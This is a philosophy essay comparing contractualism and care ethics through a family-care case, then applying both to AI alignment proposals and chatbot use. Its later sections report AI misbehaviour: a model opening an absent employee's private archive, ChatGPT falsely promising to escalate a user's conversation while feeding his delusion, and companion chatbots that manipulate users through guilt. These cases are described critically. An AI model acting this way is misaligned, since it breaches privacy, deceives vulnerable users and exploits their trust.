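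The reply is weaker for the loan and the trip to the sea. People without clean water also live under the principle for decades, and few of them have a friend with 50 dollars to spare. They lose a great deal, and gain almost nothing, when people are permitted to spend freely on their own friends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ashford uses reasoning like this to defend what she calls the Stringent Principle, which requires people to make even great sacrifices, such as giving away most of their income, to prevent something very bad. Thomas Nagel suspects that in the world as it is, every principle of aid may be open to reasonable rejection, because it will either demand too much from the point of view of the rich or do too little from the point of view of the poor.

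The most promising compromise limits what people have to give over time instead of testing each purchase separately. Ana would have to give a fair share of what she has, which may be very little while she has no wages. After that she could take Luis to the sea without checking whether somebody needed the money more. Purdy accepts that past help can count, but only enough to keep friendship possible. The argument from whole lives supports a more generous limit, though it does not determine how generous. A rich man like Marco might still have to give a lot before he could spend freely on his friends.

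Care ethicists also need to say when a stranger comes first, since no sensible care ethicist would leave Chris to the alligator. They may object more to how contractualists expect Ana to think. Bernard Williams discussed Charles Fried's example of a man who can save either his wife or a stranger, but not both. If he saves her because she is his wife and because morality permits it in such situations, Williams said, he has "one thought too many". Contractualists can answer that principles can limit what people do even when people aren't thinking about them. Most people, for example, never think of stealing a kidney for a friend.

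Adams suggests that considerations of what we owe each other are better suited to setting the boundaries of a life than to providing its centre. This seems right in Ana's case. Luis is currently at the centre of her life, and contractualists need not claim that he is there because of a principle.

### Two carers who do the same things

A principle that limits what people do does not settle how much their attitudes matter. Suppose two paid carers, Nadia and Joan, take turns looking after Luis while Ana rests. Both arrive on time, warm the towels and wash him in the order he is used to. Nadia wants him to be comfortable, while Joan feels nothing for him and does everything properly because her employer inspects her work.

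Scanlon (2008), in *Moral Dimensions*, argues that whether an act is permissible usually does not depend on the reasons for which someone does it. Gibbard, in *Shoulds and Shouldn'ts*, illustrates the distinction with a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture purely for the publicity. The tyrant does what morality requires, but not for the reasons that make it required. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses another case, in which a dying patient in great pain wants a drug that will both relieve the pain and cause death. If a doctor may give the drug, he may do so even if he hopes to inherit the patient's money. His greed is relevant to how we judge him, but it does not make the act wrong. By the same reasoning, if Nadia treats Luis permissibly, so does Joan.

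Part of Scanlon's argument, as Lillehammer (2010) reports in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, is that questions of permissibility arise only about options people can choose between. Joan can choose whether to warm the towel, but she cannot simply choose to see Luis's comfort as a reason for warming it. Lillehammer replies that people who see several ends as equally reasonable may be able to choose among them. If Joan thinks that her wages and Luis's comfort are both worth working for, perhaps she can decide to work for his comfort, but this reply does not apply if his comfort means nothing to her.

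Kittay, who holds that labour without a caring attitude is not good care, would probably doubt that Joan could match Nadia's care for long. Sooner or later the water will run over a sore place and Luis will flinch, and Nadia is more likely than Joan to notice. Kittay also thinks that affection can turn unpleasant intimate tasks into times of trust that are gratifying and dignifying for both people.

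### What is missing from Joan's care

Contractualists can accept much of this. Scanlon agrees that people's intentions help us predict what they will do, so Joan's indifference gives Ana a good reason to monitor her. Contractualists can also require Joan to pay attention, since she can choose to do that. Luis's trustee could reject a principle that let carers work through a checklist without looking at his face, so a carer who does not look would wrong him, whatever she feels.

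But suppose Joan does look. She has trained herself to notice every flinch and has not missed one in ten years. If attitudes mattered only as predictors, Joan's care would be as good as Nadia's, but Ana would probably still prefer Nadia.

Scanlon can explain this preference through what he calls the meaning of an act, which is the significance, for the agent and for others, of the agent's willingness to do it for the reasons they had. In one of his examples, your close friend Joe laughs at cruel jokes about you at a party. Joe has shown attitudes that do not fit with friendship, so it makes sense to see him differently. Ana might similarly stop confiding in Joan without accusing her of neglect.

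How serious this criticism is depends on what Joan's indifference consists of. Scanlon describes a Mafioso who once decides to pay for his meal because he feels like showing off. He acts permissibly but shows the owner no respect. If Joan would leave Luis in pain whenever no inspector could find out, she is like the Mafioso and lacks an attitude that everyone can expect even from strangers. If she would never do that and just feels no warmth towards Luis, it is much less clear that she has any fault.

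Joan smiles at Luis as convincingly as Nadia does, so he may never know the difference, but it could still matter to how well his life is going. In *Morality and Responsibility*, Scanlon imagines that the people he takes for good friends are deceiving him and meet every week to laugh at how gullible he is. He thinks he has good reason to want this not to be true, even if he would never find out. Luis similarly has reason to want some of the people who smile at him to mean it. In *Value and Friendship*, Hurka (2014) denies that friendship refutes a view of value that Scanlon rejects, but he thinks a plausible version of that view would also treat friendship as a good that involves appropriate attitudes. So contractualists can say that something is missing from Luis's life as well as from Joan's character.

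They can also say that pretending to care is sometimes wrong. Scanlon allows that people's reasons for acting can indirectly affect whether an act is permissible, when they mislead others about those reasons. In one of his examples, someone feigns concern for a wealthy relative's health to benefit from the will. Similarly, if Joan falsely tells Ana that she has grown fond of Luis so that Ana will keep her on, she wrongs Ana by deceiving her, but a carer who openly says that it is just a job does not wrong her in this way.

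Lillehammer thinks intentions sometimes matter more directly than this. Suppose someone tells your friends, in front of you, that the judges eliminated you in the first round of a talent contest. It is true, and it would have come out anyway, but he says it to humiliate you. Scanlon would look for a more basic explanation of the wrong, such as a rule against taking advantage of people's vulnerability. Lillehammer replies that we need no further explanation once we understand the act was a deliberate humiliation. It may be wrong even if you are so used to his bullying that you no longer mind.

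Some acts of care may depend on intention in the same way. A nurse who holds Luis's hand to take his pulse is not trying to comfort him, though he may feel comforted. If comforting people involves wanting them to feel better, Joan and Nadia are not doing the same things after all, and Joan cannot comfort Luis just by copying Nadia's movements. This is plausible for comforting someone or keeping them company, but much less plausible for washing and feeding, which can be done well whatever the carer's motive.

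### Whether anyone can demand a caring attitude

Luis, then, has reason to want people around him who care about him. It is harder to show that Joan owes him this, because, as Baier said of parental love, people cannot love at will. Joan might try to become fond of Luis and fail. If a principle required her to succeed, her failure would be wrong even though she could not help it.

Scanlon partly avoids this difficulty because he does not think that blame requires control. He thinks blame is often appropriate because of people's attitudes, which may not be up to them. A contractualist could therefore criticise Marco for feeling nothing for his father without claiming that he could have chosen to feel more. Scanlon would probably class this with failing to care about one's children, which he counts as a moral fault outside what we owe to each other. He separates such faults by our different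 reasons for caring about them, which he calls the remorse test. Marco might feel remorse for leaving all the work to Ana because he could not justify it to her, and for his coldness because of what his father should have meant to him.

Care ethicists may object that this puts love at the edge of morality when it belongs near the centre. But treating love as something people can claim also causes problems. If Luis could demand affection from Joan, so could everyone else she looks after. A woman who washes six strangers a day for low pay can strongly object to a principle that makes her owe them all affection as well as work. Employers could also use such a principle to argue that good carers should not care about money. Even Ana may find, after years of broken sleep, that she feels nothing for Luis. He would have lost something important, but she would not have wronged him.

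People can still make affection more likely. Joan could ask Ana what Luis was like before he became ill, learn the songs he responds to, and sit with him while he eats. A principle could reasonably require some of this, especially from relatives. Kant similarly thought people should cultivate sympathy by not avoiding the poor and the sick.

Employers have more power than carers over whether carers grow fond of the people they look after. An agency that gives Joan fifteen minutes in each house, and sends her to different houses every week, makes it very hard for her to grow fond of anyone. Luis's trustee could reject a principle that permitted such a rota when a better one was affordable. A principle could require Joan's employer to give her enough time with Luis to get to know him, though no principle can require her to become fond of him.

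## AI systems designed to act on hypothetical agreement

If Joan's agency let an AI system draw up its rota, the system would have to weigh what Luis, Ana, Joan and many other people have at stake. AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act on values that people can endorse, face the same problem on a larger scale, because people's values conflict. Some propose that AI systems should do what the people affected would agree to under fair conditions, so that nobody imposes their values on everyone else.

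The usual alternative is to train systems on people's preferences. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object that a ranking of preferences does not record why anyone prefers something. Ana's ranking would show that she put her father before her job, but not whether she did it out of love or because her relatives pressed her. They want richer models of what people value, including contractualist ones. They mention both agreements based on mutual self-interest and principles nobody could reasonably reject, but do not choose between the two, and the choice matters a great deal for Luis.

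### From actual bargaining to cached rules

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) make the most developed proposal in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*. They define a contract as an agreement that self-interested agents join freely, without deception, manipulation or coercion, because each expects to do better than with their best outside option. Despite the paper's title, this definition is closer to Gauthier's contractarianism than to Scanlon's contractualism. They acknowledge that they assume mutual benefit, and say that much of their account would also fit the alternative goal of finding the solution that nobody could reasonably reject.

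They suggest measuring mutual benefit with a formula from the mathematician John Nash. For each person, we take the gain from an arrangement over a "non-cooperative baseline", or fallback position. We then multiply the gains:

Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δuₙ

The best arrangement is the one with the largest product of gains. Multiplying favours balanced gains, since 30 × 30 is 900 while 50 × 10 is 500.

No system could work this out for every decision, so Levine and colleagues describe approximations that take fewer resources. These differ in how the agreement is reached and what it covers. Real people can negotiate, as they do in citizens' assemblies, or the system can simulate their negotiation or reuse the result of an earlier one. The agreement may cover a single case, the weight to give each person's welfare, or a rule for many similar cases. Applying a stored, or "cached", rule takes the fewest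 resources.

A system that understands why a rule exists can also tell when to make an exception. In one of their examples, a town bans noise after 10 p.m., but everyone near a New Year's Eve party has agreed to it. A system that treats the ban as a substitute for the neighbours' agreement could let the party continue past 10.

A "resource rational" system weighs the time and effort a method takes against the better decision it may produce. It picks the method with the highest expected product of gains after subtracting burdens such as computing time and the trouble of asking people questions. This is sensible in general, but it could work badly in care. In the paper's experiment, the instructions tell the model to apply a rule if the case is standard *or* the stakes are low. Much of good care consists of attending to unusual details with low stakes, such as whether the radio is on at mealtimes,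 and a system following these instructions would tend to overlook them.

### What the experiment tested

Levine and colleagues tested whether language models could use these methods. They developed their prompts on 130 cases in which a rich stranger offers a man called Hank money to do something to the property of a neighbour who is away. In the easy cases, the payment is small and the damage large, such as ten cents for pouring concrete down the drains. In the hard cases, the payment is enormous and the damage trivial, such as a million dollars for replacing one flower with a plastic one.

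A further 240 cases, half easy and half hard, involve AI agents. In one hard case, an AI assistant could save a project by retrieving a work email from the private archive of Chloe, an employee who is travelling and cannot be reached. Saving the project would bring the team a $1.2 million bonus pool and give Chloe two years of job security.

The researchers gave the cases to four models (DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini) with four prompts. One prompt asked only for a verdict, one told the model to apply simple rules, one told it to simulate a negotiation, and one let it choose between rules and negotiation. Nearly all answers to the easy cases were correct under every prompt. On the hard cases, the models did badly when they followed rules and were almost perfect when they simulated a negotiation, though negotiation used the most text. When the models could choose,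 their accuracy was high and the amount of text they used was in between. In Chloe's case, DeepSeek R1 refused to open the archive when it followed rules and opened it when it simulated a negotiation.

These results show that models can simulate a negotiation, but not that they should. The researchers set the correct answers according to what would benefit everyone involved. In the negotiation prompt, they told the model to look for this mutual benefit and to ignore any prior assumptions about rights.

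The prompt also included an instruction to assume that the decision need not set a precedent. Scanlon would ask whether anyone could reject a principle that lets assistants search private files whenever they predict that the owner would consent, but this instruction removes that question. He thinks people need shared conventions to have any privacy, and that breaking such a convention is wrong if the convention is widely accepted and neither unfair nor needlessly burdensome. Chloe might be glad of her bonus and still object to living under a principle that allows these searches. An exception for emergencies might survive her objection, but the model would have to consider how the exception affects everyone's privacy.

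Hank's hard cases raise another problem. His neighbour would presumably agree to lose a flower for part of the million dollars, but nothing in the story makes Hank share the money. Similarly, a simulated Ana might agree to give up her job in return for payments that the real Marco never makes.

### Building reasons one person at a time

Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme (2026), in *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*, follow Scanlon much more closely. They have in mind home assistants and social robots, which must act among people with conflicting interests. Their framework works as follows:

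1. The designers list the people an action would affect, the relevant facts, and a set of values such as privacy and autonomy.
2. Each person gets a weight for how strongly a fact bears on each value, from that person's own point of view. If the weight reaches a set threshold, the person has a moral reason.
3. Rules turn each reason into an argument for or against the action. As in Scanlon's theory, people can object only on their own behalf.
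4. The strongest single argument wins, however many weaker ones there are on the other side.

In their example, a home assistant knows that someone has secretly smoked a cigarette and must decide whether to tell the smoker's partner. The threshold is 2. The smoker gives privacy a weight of 3, which produces an argument against telling. The partner gives autonomy a weight of 2, because knowing would allow better-informed choices, and this produces an argument for telling. Since 3 is more than 2, the assistant doesn't tell the partner.

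The framework would include Luis only if someone put him on the list. Ana could not object to his pain on his behalf. Someone would also have to choose his weights. The framework's symbol for indifference ranks with the lowest weight, so a designer who used it whenever Luis gave no clear sign would give his objections the lowest rank.

Ana might also do badly if she is so devoted to Luis that she gives her own lost sleep a weight of 1. The filter would then remove her objection before anyone compares it with Marco's. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues defend this kind of filtering on the grounds that people cannot reasonably reject a principle for reasons outside their own values. But generic reasons are supposed to protect someone like Ana whether or not she minds losing sleep, so the framework is less faithful to Scanlon here than it aims to be.

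Designers could fix this by basing the weights on what anyone in Ana's position would have reason to want. They would often have to supply the weights anyway, since Marcos-Vidal and colleagues expect designers to set them or systems to infer them from context. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues admit that people who state their own weights could manipulate the result, as Marco could by exaggerating how much he values his free time. They also acknowledge that the framework judges one action at a time, so one more broken night will usually look like a small burden on Ana, even if she has already had a thousand.

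A simpler approach is to tell a language model to reason like Scanlon. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) did this in *OMIT the Action* while building a test of whether models are biased towards doing nothing. They had GPT-4.1 mini judge 657 dilemmas in five roles, including a contractualist based on Scanlon and a care ethicist based on Noddings. In each role, the model judged each dilemma twice, once when the agent had to act to bring about an outcome and once when the agent had to act to stop it. The contractualist and the care ethicist consistently favoured opposite outcomes in 48 dilemmas, or about 7 per cent. The care ethicist and a utilitarian did so in 128.

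This fits the impression that the two theories usually agree about what to do, but it is weak evidence. It shows how one model plays two roles, and in many of the remaining dilemmas, a role gave inconsistent answers. The instructions may also have exaggerated the disagreement. They told the contractualist not to appeal directly to care relationships as primary reasons, though being someone's daughter can give a person generic reasons.

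### Dividing 100 units

An example shows how much depends on whether a system bargains or tests what people could reasonably reject. Suppose Ana and Marco can create 100 units of benefit by cooperating over their father's care. The units already account for the work each of them does, and they can transfer units without loss. The product of their gains is then largest when the gains are equal, so each gets their fallback position plus an equal share of the surplus, which is the 100 units minus both fallbacks.

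If Ana and Marco both have a fallback of 20, the surplus is 60 and they get 50 each. Ana's fallback is much worse than Marco's, though. If hers is 0 and his is 40, the surplus is still 60, but she gets 30 and he gets 70. This is an example of what Sen calls cooperative conflict. Bargainers also have an incentive to improve their fallbacks, as *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) points out, so Marco would gain by making himself even harder to reach.

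We now add Luis as a party. Without an agreement he would be hungry and frightened, so we give him a fallback of −30, where 0 means he neither suffers nor benefits.

| Fallbacks | Surplus | Ana gets | Marco gets | Luis gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana 20, Marco 20 | 60 | 50 | 50 | Not a party |
| Ana 0, Marco 40 | 60 | 30 | 70 | Not a party |
| Ana 0, Marco 40, Luis −30 | 90 | 30 | 70 | 0 |
| Ana 0, Marco 40, Luis −60 | 120 | 40 | 80 | −20 |

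With a fallback of −30, Luis takes part in the bargaining and ends with nothing. By the formula's measure he does as well as his children, since all three gain 30, but his gain only lifts him out of misery, from −30 to zero. Ana and Marco get exactly what they would have got without him. If he would be even worse off without an agreement, at −60, he ends up below zero and his children get more. He might, for example, have to sign over his savings in return for being fed.

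Other bargaining formulas do not help him. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes two. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives everyone the same fraction of the most they could have gained, and the egalitarian solution makes the smallest gain as large as possible. When people can transfer benefits freely, both give the same results as Nash's formula, because they also measure gains from each person's fallback.

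Without free transfers, bargaining can give the needier person less even when the fallbacks are equal. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* considers two people dividing a pie. One values every slice equally, while the other gains much more from the first slices than from later ones. Nash's formula gives the second person a third of the pie, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives them about 38 per cent. Ana is in the second person's position if she urgently needs next month's rent and Marco is adding to his savings.

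A veto would not help Luis much either. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had a language model play three representatives, each instructed to do the best for its own group. One representative made the only offer, and if any of them voted against it, every group got its fallback. In all 60 games of the final experiment, the representative whose group stood to lose asked for a plan that would benefit everyone, but the one making the offer proposed such a plan in only 6. Showing the proposer how many groups would gain under each plan raised this to 31, about as many as would be expected from choosing at random.

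In one game, a representative with a fallback of 42 points asked for a plan giving its group 58. It received an offer of 33 instead and vetoed it. The representative kept the 42 points but could not use the veto to bring the better plan to a vote. Luis's veto would likewise guarantee him only −30. Without a veto he might get even less, since all 15 deals that passed by majority vote in an earlier study by Ali left one group worse off.

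### The same case under reasonable rejection

Under Scanlon's test, being able to walk away is not a ground for objecting to a principle. A principle that allowed Ana and Marco to abandon Luis would leave him at −30, which gives his trustee a stronger objection than either of them could raise. The misery Luis would face without an agreement, which reduced his share in the bargain, is therefore the reason his children may not simply leave.

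The bargain divides the 100 units into 0 for Luis, 30 for Ana and 70 for Marco, while equal shares would give each about 33. Luis can object to the bargain because he would gain about 33 from equal shares, and Marco can object to equal shares because he would lose about 37. If we compared only these amounts, Marco's objection would be slightly stronger.

But a benefit may matter more to someone who would be worse off without it. Parfit defended this view, and Scanlon is inclined to accept it. Luis would have nothing under the bargain, while Marco would still have 33 under equal shares, so Luis has the stronger objection and his trustee can reasonably reject the bargain. Any unequal division leaves someone with less than 33 who can ask for a justification, and a worse fallback is not an acceptable one. By the same reasoning, Ana and Marco get 50 each when they are the only parties, whatever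 their fallbacks.

Equal shares are only a starting point, though, because people may have other reasons for wanting more. If some of the units come from Marco's salary, he can object that people have reason to want control over what they earn. He could make this objection even if he had no way of leaving. His fallback of 40 may reflect both his earnings, which give him some claim, and his distance from Luis, which gives him none. Scanlon's method requires us to separate these, but it does not determine how many units his earnings are worth. Nash's formula gives an exact answer, which is an advantage for anyone who has to build a system, but it does so by treating every source of bargaining power as a claim.

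### Parties, spokesmen and baselines

Both methods need someone to decide who the parties are. In Levine and colleagues' experiment, the negotiation prompt leaves the model to "identify stakeholders". DeepSeek R1 did this well in Chloe's case, listing her, her boss, the team, the company and its clients. But if Marco asked a model how to divide the costs of care with his sister Ana, it could easily list only the two of them. They would not see the mistake in their shares, since Ana gets 30 and Marco gets 70 whether or not Luis is a party with a fallback of −30. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) makes the general point that agreeing on a fair procedure does not settle which people and which values should count.

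Someone also has to speak for Luis. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) distinguishes AI delegates, which do what people say they want, from AI trustees, which act in people's best interests even when these differ from their immediate preferences. Researchers usually test delegates against people's own survey answers. Luis cannot fill in a survey, so nobody could check a delegate's predictions about him this way. An AI trustee, like a human one, would need a view of what is good for him. Levine and colleagues allow a simulation to fill in unknown facts about people with reasonable assumptions, but assumptions about old men in general would leave out what Ana has learned about her father.

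The baseline may be the hardest part. Giving Luis a fallback of −30 assumes that Ana would stop looking after him if the negotiations failed, and she would not. Suppose she would carry on alone without an agreement, leaving Luis at 20, herself at −20 and Marco at 40. The surplus is then 60, so each gains 20, and Luis ends up with 40, Ana with 0 and Marco with 60. Compared with the earlier bargain, Ana's devotion gives her father 40 more units, 30 from her share and 10 from Marco's. Nash's formula does not determine whether the baseline should include that devotion.

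Reasonable rejection also needs a baseline, because people can call something a burden only by comparing it with something else. Any change burdens Marco compared with the family's present arrangement, but that arrangement burdens Ana compared with equal shares. Scanlon avoids favouring the present arrangement by comparing principles with each other, but a person or a system still has to decide which principles to compare.

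### Which objections apply to which design

The main care-ethical objections to contractarianism apply directly to a system that maximises Nash's product. The parties seek their own advantage, the terms reflect unequal power, and the person who needs most may receive least. The system also treats Marco as owing his father nothing until Marco finds an agreement worth joining, which ignores unchosen duties. Levine and colleagues could avoid much of this by adopting reasonable rejection, the alternative they mention, while still choosing between methods that take less or more effort.

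Making the simulated bargainers self-interested has one advantage for carers, which is that a simulated Ana, like the parties in Hampton's test, will not accept bad terms out of love. But Hampton's test counts only legitimate interests, and Nash's formula has no such restriction.

The argumentation framework avoids the objections about self-interest and bargaining power because it compares people's reasons, not what they could fall back on without an agreement. It is more vulnerable to the objection that carers can be too devoted to notice that they have a complaint, at least while it relies on the weights that carers themselves assign to reasons. It also does little to explain where duties to parents come from, so designers would have to write those duties into its rules.

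The complaint that contract theories are too general applies to some of these designs more than others. A full simulation of a negotiation can use everything the system knows about Luis, including tastes that Scanlon's generic reasons leave out. Cached rules include very little of this. The argumentation framework can represent only concerns that fall under a value on its list, and Marcos-Vidal and colleagues say that it cannot discover new values. If the list contains health and privacy but nothing about being hurried, the framework cannot represent Luis's objection to a carer who washes him too fast.

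Kittay's view that moral deliberation needs attentive perception is a problem for all these designs. They can't compare Luis's fear of the bath with Joan's lack of time until a person or system has noticed that he is afraid.

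## People who depend on AI, and people who care for others with its help

AI systems already affect dependants and carers, mostly through ordinary chatbots rather than systems designed to simulate bargaining. People ask chatbots for advice, confide in them and sometimes fall in love with them. Suppose Ana puts a tablet with a voice assistant beside the chair of her father, Luis, and uses the same assistant herself at night. Luis may take it for a friend, and he can't tell whether its answers are true. Ana can judge its advice, but she is exhausted and has few other people to ask.

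### Attachment to a chatbot

Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI ran one of the first large trials of how a month of chatbot use affects people. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), they asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss whatever they liked, a set personal topic or a set impersonal one. They then measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

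On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely, but they socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so something else, such as the holidays, may explain both changes. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more, even after accounting for their differences at the start. But they chose how long to talk, and a bad month may have led some of them to talk more. People who used the voice versions seemed to end up less lonely and less dependent than those who used text, but this advantage disappeared among heavy users.

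In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1, to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The warm versions joked, expressed emotion, claimed to have experiences of their own and showed interest in the user, while the cold ones were formal and distant. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

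At first, people found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones by 11 points on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap shrank to 4. The warm versions still produced more attachment. Their users felt sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points, and were more interested in having AI companions in future, but their emotional and social health was no better. Across all versions, 23 per cent of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person developed this pattern.

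This is good evidence that developers can create attachment without giving people much of lasting value. They may do it by accident, because they usually train chatbots on people's ratings of single conversations, where warmth appeals most. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway to the level of warmth that produced the most attachment.

Chatbots can also crowd out human company when people use them only for practical tasks. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either one day or two weeks. Most of them used ChatGPT mainly to get things done. Loneliness fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation more in the two-week group, who also saw more of other people in person. The difference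 in loneliness remained two weeks after they could use AI again. The effect was small, and 42 per cent of the two-week group noticed little or no change in their social lives. The study also included only people willing to stop for $40 a week, so those who rely on AI most may have declined to take part.

None of these trials suggests that chatbots seriously harm most users, but averages can hide severe harm to individuals. Cole (2026) reports in *Tell Everyone* that Austin Gordon died by suicide at 40 after allegedly becoming emotionally reliant on ChatGPT. His death has led to a lawsuit against OpenAI.

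Users have strong generic reasons to reject a principle that lets companies design chatbots to make people attached to them, because they want control over their time and affections. A company could object to a ban because it would lose money, but this carries little weight if the attachment does users no good. Some users have a better objection to a ban. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) reports interviews in which young adults with AI partners valued having support at any hour without burdening their friends and families. A principle against all warm chatbots would take this support away.

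They have much less reason to reject a ban on chatbots that play on guilt. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) describes companions that express needs of their own, so that users feel responsible for them. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him of her love. If the company is counting on her sense of responsibility to keep her using its product, her trust in the companion fails Baier's test, because she would probably trust it less once she realised this.

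Caring for someone takes more than not manipulating them. Another participant's parents did not support her going to a concert, and her AI companion replied that they might not understand how precious that kind of emotional fulfilment was to her. This may have comforted her or widened a rift with her parents. We can't tell which from a general principle, because it depends on her and on them.

The two approaches differ most over a contented user. Suppose a man with an honest, undemanding chatbot gradually stops seeing his friends and says he prefers it this way. Nobody has wronged him, so a contractualist may have no objection. A care ethicist would still think he was losing something, and would want the chatbot to encourage him to ring a friend. Occasional encouragement seems right, but he could reasonably object to daily nagging.

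### Users who cannot check the answers

Luis retired years ago, but most evenings he asks the assistant when he has to leave for work. If it corrects him, he gets upset, and if it gives him a time, he may put on his coat and go out. Ana asks him what his job was like, which usually calms him. His trustee could accept an assistant that did the same, because this neither frightens nor deceives him. The trustee could reject a principle that let the assistant give whatever answer kept him talking.

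False answers are most dangerous when someone relies on the assistant to do something. In 2025 ChatGPT spent nearly a month encouraging Allan Brooks to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025), which draws on over a million words of the conversation, reports that when Brooks realised what had happened and wanted OpenAI to know, ChatGPT falsely promised to escalate the conversation for review. It insisted that it would do so when he questioned this.

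Brooks could at least recover from his delusion and warn other people, but if Luis fell and the assistant falsely told him that it had called Ana, he might lie on the floor for hours waiting for her. His trustee has an overwhelming objection to any principle that allows this. Adler also found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. Good care involves responding to signs of trouble as well as detecting them.

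Companies have started to make special rules for children. In August 2026 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for users it identifies as 13 to 17 years old (Elgan, 2026, *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*). This version restricts material on subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders, and it is not allowed to suggest that it has feelings for the user. Parents with linked accounts get alerts in a few high-risk situations but cannot read the conversations. These measures may not be enough. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reports that the chatbot failed in five key areas when Common Sense Media tested it.

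Elgan argues that by offering the teen version, OpenAI in effect admits that it knows how to make its chatbot less harmful, and leaves the harmful features on for adults because those features are profitable. This argument is too hasty for some of the restrictions, because adults have good reason to want frank information about dangerous subjects. It is more convincing for the rule about feelings, because adults have no obvious reason to want a chatbot to hint that it is fond of them when it isn't, unless they have knowingly asked for role-play.

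Age limits also leave out Luis, who needs at least as much protection as a teenager. The assistant could try to infer from his speech that he has dementia, but people who are tired or speaking a second language can sound confused too, and they could reasonably resent a system that quietly treated them as incapable. Ana could switch on extra protections for him, but if these let her read everything, he would lose what privacy he has left. Alerts without transcripts seem a fair compromise for Luis as well as for teenagers. Other protections would hardly inconvenience competent adults and could apply to everyone, such as a rule that an assistant must never claim to have called for help when it hasn't.

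The trials provide little evidence about how someone like Luis would respond to a chatbot. Fang and colleagues found that older participants tended to be more dependent on the chatbot at the end of the month, but the participants' average age was 40, and all of them could fill in questionnaires about themselves.

Even an honest and soothing assistant could leave Luis worse off. If he sits quietly while it talks to him, his son may stop ringing every Sunday, and the agency that employs Joan may decide he needs fewer visits. Contractualists and care ethicists can both object, because people with dementia have strong reason to want human company, and only somebody in the room can notice some of Luis's needs.

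### Ana's question at two in the morning

Suppose Ana tells the assistant that her father has been up four times tonight, that Marco refuses to help and that she doesn't know how much longer she can go on. An assistant designed only to please her might praise her devotion and suggest a breathing exercise.

A contractualist would want the assistant to recognise that Marco owes her help. The assistant has heard only her side, so it should not condemn him outright. It also must not advise her to walk out while Luis has nobody else. It could help her find emergency respite care, then write to Marco about what their father's care involves and which parts he could take over.

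A care ethicist would start with how Ana is doing. Ana may be too tired to think about fairness, and may need to know who could come tomorrow so that she can sleep. She may also want to talk about her father without anyone treating him only as a burden. A good answer could address these needs first and leave Marco until the morning.

It is harder to know what the assistant should do if Ana never mentions Marco. If it attended only to her immediate needs, it might help her sleep better and organise Luis's medicines, which would let her carry on doing all the work. Contractualists, and care ethicists who accept a standard of fairness, have a reason to want the assistant to ask whether anyone else could share the work.

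Good support from a chatbot could even prolong the unfairness. The young adults in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* were relieved not to burden other people, but Ana ought to burden her brother Marco. If she tells a chatbot how bad things are instead of him, he can go on believing that she is managing.

Zhao and colleagues did not study family carers, but their results suggest that this kind of substitution happens. When the two-week group described how their social lives had changed, about 8 per cent of the answers mentioned turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. The group as a whole also reported more social support. Ana might not benefit in the same way. She can't easily leave the house and her friends are asleep when she most needs advice, so without the assistant she might have nobody to ask.

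How Ana uses AI probably matters. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who discussed emotional and personal subjects for a month had slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics. The first group did no worse than people who had talked to the chatbot only once, so they may have missed a benefit rather than been harmed. People also rated the warm versions of the chatbot no more helpful than the cold ones. An assistant could therefore help Ana fill in a benefits form or write to her brother without pretending to love her.

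Suppose Ana wants to send Marco an angry email. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from OpenAI's current rules for its models that mentions a case like this. The model may point out that the user might regret the email, but it should not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as her decision. This is a sensible safeguard against paternalism. But on reflection Ana might regret her polite emails more than the angry one, and an assistant that always advised her to calm down would mostly help Marco, who has benefited from her restraint for years.

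### What company rules say about care

The passage about the email comes from the Model Spec, in which OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026 around five values, including care, as it explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care means attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following relevant social and professional norms, and doing work that people can rely on. Human agency, another of the values, means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

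The first part of this definition matters for Luis, who is affected by Ana's conversations even when he is not the user. The definition as a whole is closer to what Kittay calls the labour of care than to the attitude of care, because Joan, who washes Luis properly but feels nothing for him, could meet it.

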